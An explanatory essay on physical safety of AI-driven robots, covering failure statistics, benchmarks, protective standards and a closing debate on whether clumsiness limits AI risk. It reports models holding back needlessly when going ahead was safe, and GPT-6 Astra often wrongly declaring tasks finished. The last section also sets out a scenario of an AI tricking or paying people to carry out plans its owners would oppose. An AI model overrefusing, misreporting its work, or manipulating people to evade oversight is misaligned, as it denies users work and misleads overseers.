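Training a single model to go straight from camera images to movements removes some of the hidden assumptions, because the model has no separate parts that can conflict. But it still has to work with a particular body, battery and stop button, and engineers can no longer test its perception separately from its planning. Testing the whole robot instead is the most direct way to find these failures, but it is slow.

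### How many trials it takes

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that even a robot that gets 99% of its movements right will make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

Tasks with several steps are harder still. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent. If bad lighting causes all the failures, they will tend to happen in the same attempts, and the task's success rate could be as high as 95%. Mistakes can also lower the success rate by making later mistakes more likely, as in mathematical models of imitation learning.

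Noticing failures helps a great deal. If the robot detects every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 97.5%. Retrying won't work if the first attempt broke the cup.

Testers may never see a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 laboratory attempts could still fail about one time in seven.

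To show that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 movements, a tester needs 300,000 movements without a failure, or about 474,000 if there is one failure. A robot making 10,000 movements a day could complete the 300,000 in a month. But a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be far too high for injuries, since this robot would cause one every ten days. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 million would take the same robot about 82 years.

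Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016, for self-driving cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

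A large fleet can cover that distance much faster, but mostly by carrying passengers, so the public takes part in the test. Strictly speaking, the mileage count also restarts whenever the software changes, because an update can introduce new failures, such as Waymo's school-bus violations.

These numbers apply when the tester knows only how many trials succeeded, but engineers usually know more. Suppose one cup in 1,000 is wet, and a robot drops a fifth of the wet cups and none of the dry ones. In 10,000 ordinary trials it would drop about two. A tester who deliberately wets 100 cups will see about 20 drops, and can multiply that 20% by 1 in 1,000 to get the everyday drop rate of 1 in 5,000. This method, called importance sampling, requires far fewer trials, but the tester has to know that wetness matters and roughly what fraction of cups are wet.

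### Looking for failures in advance

Several research groups are trying to find failures before they happen. Carnegie Mellon researchers working with Siemens simulated a humanoid in many situations to find those from which it can't stop safely. Their system, PRISM, uses importance sampling to concentrate on rare but critical states, and warns an operator when the robot may be entering one. Siemens demonstrated it on a commercial robot just over four feet tall. The CMU Robotics Institute reports no rates for missed dangers or false alarms. PRISM addresses both rare events and the difficulty of stopping a humanoid safely, but it can find only the dangers that its simulator includes.

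AI systems can also search for faults in robot programs. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, in which a coding agent runs a program in a simulator, compares images from before and after each step, rewrites whatever went wrong and runs it again. On LIBERO-PRO, this process and a library of earlier fixes raised the average success rate from 14% to 62%, and an automated search through variations of the programs added another 10 points. Nobody has to list the possible faults beforehand, so this partly addresses the qualification problem. However, ASPIRE finds only faults that occur in simulation, and it repairs programs, which are much easier to inspect and fix than trained policies.

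Another approach is to estimate a policy's uncertainty. Engineers can train several copies of the policy and have the robot stop when their outputs differ too much, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. They can use past trials to set the threshold for stopping, but the resulting error rate holds only if future situations resemble those trials. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy learned from the same recordings that "red" means reaching down, they would probably all reach down, and the robot would not stop.

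Testing policies in a learned world model is cheaper than testing them on a robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies in a learned simulator and in reality on four tasks, from 20 starting positions per task. The scores correlated strongly, though the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of the tasks. The correlation makes the simulator useful for picking the best of several policies. But the comparison gives little evidence about unexpected failures, because the starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data.

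Moravec predicted something similar for the 2020s. He imagined a robot that would rehearse beef Stroganoff many times in simulation before cooking it, so that mistakes such as banging its elbow on a cabinet would happen in the simulation. He also warned that building good simulators would take a large community of patient researchers, because simulators need information that a camera can't supply, such as how much force it takes to turn a tap.

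All these methods need a way to tell whether an attempt failed. A conventional simulator can often check this from its own record of where everything is, but a real trial usually needs a person or a model to monitor it. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 VLM-based detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on a test called FailBench. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

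Suppose a detector correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and it monitors a robot that succeeds in 95% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch about 38 of the 50 failures and report about 220 successes as failures, so roughly 85% of its failure reports would be false alarms.

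## What the failures mean for the safety of capable autonomous systems

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the best models now do so reliably. This training improves safety less in a robot than in a chatbot, because a robot can hurt someone while carrying out a reasonable request, such as clearing a table.

A planner can explain why nobody should leave a cup at the edge of a table and still direct a robot that leaves one there. The vision-language-action model that moves the arm may have lost much of what it had learned about cups and edges, and the planner's instruction, "put the cup on the table", doesn't include the rule. Even a single model that did both jobs would have to turn "near the edge" into a distance and measure it through a camera.

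*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem action–consequence decoupling. A system approves an action because it looks sensible in its simplified model of the world, but the outcome depends on friction, weight and timing, which the model leaves out. The system can therefore cause harm even when the instruction is acceptable and the plan is valid.

### A cup at the edge of a table

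Suppose a robot is making room on a crowded table and puts a cup down with part of its base over the edge. The cup weighs 300 grams and its centre of mass is 5 millimetres inside the edge, so it stays up. In a photograph it looks as stable as any other cup. An outward push F at height h tips it over the edge if

F × h > m × g × d,

where m is the cup's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the distance from the centre of mass to the edge. For a push 8 centimetres up the side, that takes about 0.18 newtons, roughly the weight of four sheets of printer paper. In the middle of the table, the same cup would have to tip over the rim of its base, 3.5 centimetres from the centre. That would take seven times the force, and the cup would probably slide before it tipped.

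Ma and colleagues give three causes of decoupling, and the cup can illustrate all of them. One is that text seldom mentions contact points, friction or the direction of a force. "The cup is on the table" is true of both cups, and hardly anyone writes down where a cup's centre of mass is.

Another cause is execution drift, the growing difference between the planned movement and the real one. If the robot aims for a point 5 millimetres inside the table's edge and its placement error has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, about 16% of cups will fall as soon as the gripper lets go. The camera may not help much, because 5 millimetres is about one pixel when a 224-pixel-wide image covers a metre of table.

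The last is risk accumulation, where steps that are safe separately add up to something dangerous. Suppose the robot now sets down three plates, and each one nudges the cup 2 millimetres outwards. Every plate is where the user wanted it, and no single nudge would have knocked the cup off, but the third nudge knocks the cup to the floor because of the two before it.

An engineer could keep a robot from leaving cups where they might fall off a table by adding a crude rule, such as placing them at least 10 centimetres from any edge. The robot wouldn't need to understand centres of mass, and errors of a few millimetres wouldn't matter. Safety margins like this work well for many cases of decoupling, and factories routinely rely on them. They work less well when the table is too crowded to leave a margin, or when nobody anticipated the hazard.

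The survey by Ma and colleagues relies on other people's experiments, and it doesn't show that a robot has to learn about edges through its own body.

### Successful runs that break something

A success rate can completely hide this kind of harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated runs against physical safety rules as well as the task's goal. At every moment, software computes how far the robot is from breaking each rule, and a graph of that margin shows when a violation began and how long it lasted.

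In one run that counted as a success, the robot exceeded the limit on contact force but was back under it within a single control step, which a person watching the video could easily miss. In another, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to its task and left it there until the end. That would be harmless if the object were a sponge, but might not be if it were a candle.

Unsafe actions have also damaged a real robot. Li and colleagues' survey of AI systems that write robot programs cites an evaluation in which a frontier model moved a robot's gripper directly, and the researchers halted the tests on the real robot after the damage. The survey also cites a test in a driving simulator, where GPT-4 wrote the control programs. It completed 72.4% of 500 scenarios and had collisions in 4.1%, while a human driver completed 98.0% without any. GPT-4 is very old, so those rates are weak evidence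 about current models.

### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has published a series of tests, all called ASIMOV, of whether models can judge physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which introduced the first in 2025, explains that robot safety research had until recently been mostly about avoiding collisions. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also do harm without bumping into anybody, for example by handing a small child a cup of hot coffee. Preventing such harm, which the researchers call semantic safety, requires knowing what coffee and children are.

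Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, partly from the records of about 100 American hospital emergency departments. It has three parts:

- **Injury** has 319 written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the likeliest injury, say how severe it would be, and judge whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk.
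- **Video** has 287 generated clips in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The model has to recognise the danger and find the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints** has 164 pictures, each with a rule about the robot's body. For example, the robot may lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model has to point only to things it can lift.

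GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right injury 92.3% of the time on average when they only had to recognise a danger in text. Top models scored only 74% on judging whether a proposed action was safe. *ENACT* and *ActionEQA* similarly found that predicting the effect of an action is harder than recognising what is in front of the camera.

GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by less, but Google's own software generated the videos, which may have favoured a Google model. Gemini's estimate of the last safe moment to intervene was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, and a glass takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table.

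Models did worst on the constraints part, where they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Even the best models had the most trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. One picture came with the rule that the robot has a simple clamp and can't lift anything that would immediately rotate out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip, even though they had just been given the rule.

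More time to reason before answering helped the models, including the small, fast ones that a robot could run on board. Jindal and colleagues also trained models, without moving a robot, on examples of reasoning about such constraints. These models did better than every frontier model the team tested.

### ASIMOV-Agentic and Gemini Robotics 2

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests the planner's decisions while it directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a very different task from answering a question about a picture. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls involving the VLA, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the planner has to monitor the robot's surroundings.

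These are sensible things to test because in each case the planner has to act on its judgement. A planner that has correctly determined that a box weighs 25 kilograms and that its robot can lift only 20 should decline the job, because the correct answer doesn't protect anyone if the planner still sends the arm the command to lift.

*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) compiles Google's launch figures for two simpler tests in a table. One test measures whether a model follows safety instructions, and the other measures whether it detects people near the robot.

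| Score (%) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 83.4 |

Google built the old planner, from April 2026, specifically for robots, but it did far worse than two general-purpose models. Making a model better at robotics evidently doesn't make it safer around people by default.

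Its successor closed the gap about four months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, lists its training data as that of Gemini 3.5 plus extra datasets on embodied reasoning. So most of the gain probably came from better data or a better starting model, without much practice in the physical world. But Google chose and ran the tests, and it sells the winning model. The tests were also close to what its developers were trying to improve, and an outsider's test might give less favorable results.

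### An independent test

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested sixteen models on 1,632 decisions in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. In 1,092 of them the model sees one picture, and in the other 540 it sees a sequence showing what the robot has done so far. It must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person.

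A decision counts towards the score only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the hazard (such as a blade pointing towards the person about to take a knife), and proposes a next step that would deal with it. The left figure in each cell of the table is for single pictures and the right one is for sequences.

| % | Fully correct | Went ahead with a harmful request | Held back when it was safe to go ahead |
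|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.2 / 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 / 57.2 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 41.7 / 26.3 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6 / 9.6 | 24.8 / 83.5 | 26.1 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 / 13.1 | 18.0 / 13.9 | 1.9 / 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2 / 27.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.4 / 71.9 |

The best models almost never agreed to do something harmful, yet they got around four decisions in ten wrong. Many of these errors were needless caution. When it was safe to go ahead, Opus 5.5 did something else nearly half the time. Overcaution can create its own risks, because people tend to switch off or ignore a machine that keeps interrupting them, and a robot that freezes in a corridor can be a hazard.

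GPT-6 Astra's results show particularly clearly that a model can identify a risk and still fail to handle it. In some sequences, the job was acceptable but needed precautions, and Astra both chose the right response and identified the risk. Its proposed handling still failed in 27.1% of those sequences. More training on recognising hazards wouldn't fix these failures, because Astra had already recognised the hazards.

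Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, and both improved overall. On sequences, however, the trained models too often handed a person problems that a robot could have dealt with alone. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also held back in 71.9% of the sequences where going ahead was safe, compared with 47.4% before training. If a company reported only the rise from 13.1% to 27.4%, buyers would think the model had simply become better at judging danger.

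The test has weaknesses. All the scenes come from AI-generated video, and no robot carries out the answers. GPT-5 marked the explanations, although its marks agreed with people's in about 93% of a sample. GPT-6 Astra helped check the answer key before taking the test. The right response is partly a matter of opinion. When three more experts labelled a sample of 320 cases, their majority choice matched the key in 94.0% of single pictures and 91.7% of sequences. The best models chose the right response about 73% of the time on both, so disagreement among people explains only part of the shortfall.

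### Force limits, stops and safe distances

Engineers had ways to protect people from robots long before any robot could read a safety rule, and most of these protections don't depend on the robot understanding anything.

One safeguard is to limit how hard the robot can press. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, gives a maximum force for each part of the body. For a hand trapped against a surface, the limit is about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and a brief bump may be up to twice as strong. The robot's controller enforces the limit regardless of the planner's commands.

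Another is to stop the robot before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the distance at which it has to start stopping is

S = v_person × (t_react + t_stop) + v_robot × t_react + b + margin.

Here t_react is the delay before the robot begins to brake, t_stop is the time it then takes to stop, and b is the distance it covers while braking. Standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Without any margin, it has to start reacting when the approaching person is 1.1 metres away.

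A vision-language model is a poor substitute for the fast sensor in this calculation. Utomo reports that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts one image per second, so a person could walk in just after one image and go unseen until the next. With a reaction time of one second, the required distance grows to about 3.4 metres, even if the model processes each image instantly. Google's proximity test uses one metre. The model can still help by, for example, detecting that a child has entered the room and slowing the robot early, as long as a faster system handles the stop.

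Reliability is a separate problem. Engineers call a protective function "safety-rated" when they have shown that its rate of dangerous failures is below a set limit. A common level for industrial robots allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. ER 2's 93.0% is a score on a set of test cases, so the two can't be compared directly. But if the other 7% were all missed people, and somebody approached the robot ten times a day, the robot would miss someone on just over half of days if it had only one chance to see each person. More images would help if the errors were independent, but not if the person stayed crouched behind a box.

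Google seems to agree that its models shouldn't do this job alone. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But in the model's official description, Google tells customers not to use it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes version 1.5, calls the same kind of feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

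That page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but several together stop most accidents. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the planner and the proximity detector share a camera, the same glare can blind both.

Conventional protections also have gaps, so neither kind of safeguard can replace the other. A force limit doesn't stop a robot from handing coffee to a toddler. Similarly, Ma and colleagues point out that even when control software can guarantee that a robot stays within its physical limits, the robot can carry out a dangerous goal without exceeding them.

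### Standards for robots that can fall over

Existing rules fit humanoid robots poorly. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, had a major revision in 2025, but Ma and colleagues cite work arguing that it and ISO/TS 15066 are meant for structured work areas and only partly cover the varied ways people and robots work together. A robot that walks from room to room and takes new instructions every hour is much harder to assess than a fixed arm, which can be assessed together with its fence, its tools and its one job.

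Robots that have to balance are harder to stop safely. Machine standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting it, and stopping with the power still on. A humanoid collapses without power, so stopping it safely depends on its balancing software, which may be what failed. Limiting the force of its motors also doesn't limit the force of a 70-kilogram robot falling on someone.

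In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It covers workplaces. Homes are harder because they have stairs, pets and children who may push the robot. Such a standard can specify how a humanoid should stop and what happens when it falls. It is much less clear how anyone would certify a planner's judgement when the best models get 40% of the EmbodiSafety decisions wrong and developers replace them every few months.

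### Whether clumsiness protects people

Suppose a future system is much better than people at planning, writing software and persuasion, but still bad at handling physical objects. People disagree about whether its clumsiness would make it safer.

These failures might limit how much harm an autonomous system could do. A system that can't reliably use a dustpan can't run a factory by itself. Large physical projects take many steps, and small failure rates compound across them. Better reasoning wouldn't remove that limit if the system can only learn the missing facts by trying things out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in many important areas AI can improve only as fast as people can safely test it in the real world. That pace would also give people time to notice a dangerous project and stop it.

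An incompetent system can still cause accidents, because a single bad step in a long plan may be enough to hurt someone, even if the plan as a whole fails. A strong planner with poor physical grounding could be more dangerous than a mediocre one, because people would trust it with bigger jobs. They might also trust its reports, although GPT-6 Astra was usually wrong when it declared a task in the simulated kitchen finished.

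These two arguments are compatible because they are about different dangers. Weak grounding makes it harder for a system to carry out a long physical project that its owners would oppose, such as building its own power supply. It also makes accidents, such as dropping a meal, more likely in the projects they approve of. But weak grounding doesn't prevent the many harms that require no body, such as breaking into a computer or persuading someone to hand over their savings.

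The stronger challenge to the first side is that a capable system could get people to do physical work for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In his scenario, a system with only an internet connection places orders with ordinary companies, then pays or tricks someone to do the remaining physical work. The system makes the plan, and the person carries it out using their own sight, dexterity and common sense about everyday objects.

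A human operator seems to help, according to Google's figures. In Utomo's table, ER 2 scored 60.0% when it directed a real action model and 74.0% when it directed a person steering the robot. The operator could recover from a bad grasp and fill in details that the instruction left out. ER 2 still fell 26 points short of a full score, so replacing the action model with a person doesn't fix the planner's errors.

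### Two trials of people with AI help

Two experiments tested how much AI assistance helps when people do the physical work. In both, people were in charge and the model answered their questions, and neither experiment was designed to settle this dispute.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

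Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the completion rate. An analysis the researchers added afterwards pooled the individual tasks and estimated that assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect.

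This is decent evidence for the view that grounding is a limit. The novices had working hands and eyes and fluent advice, and more than nine in ten still failed. Laboratory work depends on skills that people usually learn by working next to someone experienced, and written advice is a weak replacement. But the group with only the internet failed just as often, so the trial measures what models add to a search engine and doesn't show how novices would do with no information. The models are also more than a year old, and a system that needs physical work done could hire somebody who already has the skill.

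Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) had a more favourable result for the model. Eight employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams of four, one with access to Claude, and each team tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Only that team got close to making the robot fetch the ball autonomously, though it didn't quite manage it.

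There was only one team on each side, so a single good programmer could have made the difference, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The result is still plausible, because much of the work was software. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which people do by reading documentation and writing code, while the people could see whether the robot had moved.

The team with Claude once told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away and four people in the room could see it. Someone grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The command was valid and the robot executed it correctly, so this is a small real case of action–consequence decoupling.

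The two trials probably had different results largely because of what the people in them lacked. The model could supply missing code or instructions, but it helped much less, if at all, when people lacked manual skill. A capable system that relied on people for physical work would therefore get the most from those who were already skilled, and it would need them to keep cooperating. They might refuse or go to the police, but they might also not know what they were contributing to if each of them saw only one ordinary-looking job.

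Anyone who relies on a system's physical clumsiness as a safeguard also has to keep checking that the system is still clumsy. The autumn 2026 models already move robot arms that their predecessors could only give instructions to. A safety case based on a system's limited physical abilities applies only to one model on one body. The developer would have to test those limits again after every update, both with and without skilled people available to help the model.
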